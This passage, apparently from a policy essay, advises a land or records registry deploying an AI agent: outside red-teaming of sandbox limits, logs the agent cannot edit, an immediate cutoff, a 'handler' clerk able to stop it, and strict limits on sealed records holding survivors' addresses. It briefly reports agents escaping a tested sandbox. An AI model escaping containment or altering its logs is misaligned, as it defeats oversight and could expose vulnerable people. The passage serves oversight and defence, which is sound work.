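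Before the agent starts work, the registry should have outside testers try to get past the limits, with a capable agent and plenty of time. An ordinary test isn't enough, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped from. The registry also needs logs that the agent can't edit and a way to cut off its access at once. The agent may send whatever it reads to its developers' computers, so the registry has to rely on the developers' promises about what they keep. Wood suggests that people who use opaque systems in dangerous work should think of themselves as handlers. Like the handler of a trained dog, they would get to know the system's habits and answer for what it does. The registry could apply this by naming a clerk who has worked with the agent and has the authority to stop it.

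The registry should not let the agent change the recorded owners if it can't hold the changes for review, or if the clerks have so little time that they would approve everything. Sealed records include the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, and such an address can't be made secret again after the wrong person has read it. The registry should therefore refuse any access to sealed records unless the agent needs them for its task and the limits have survived a serious attack.
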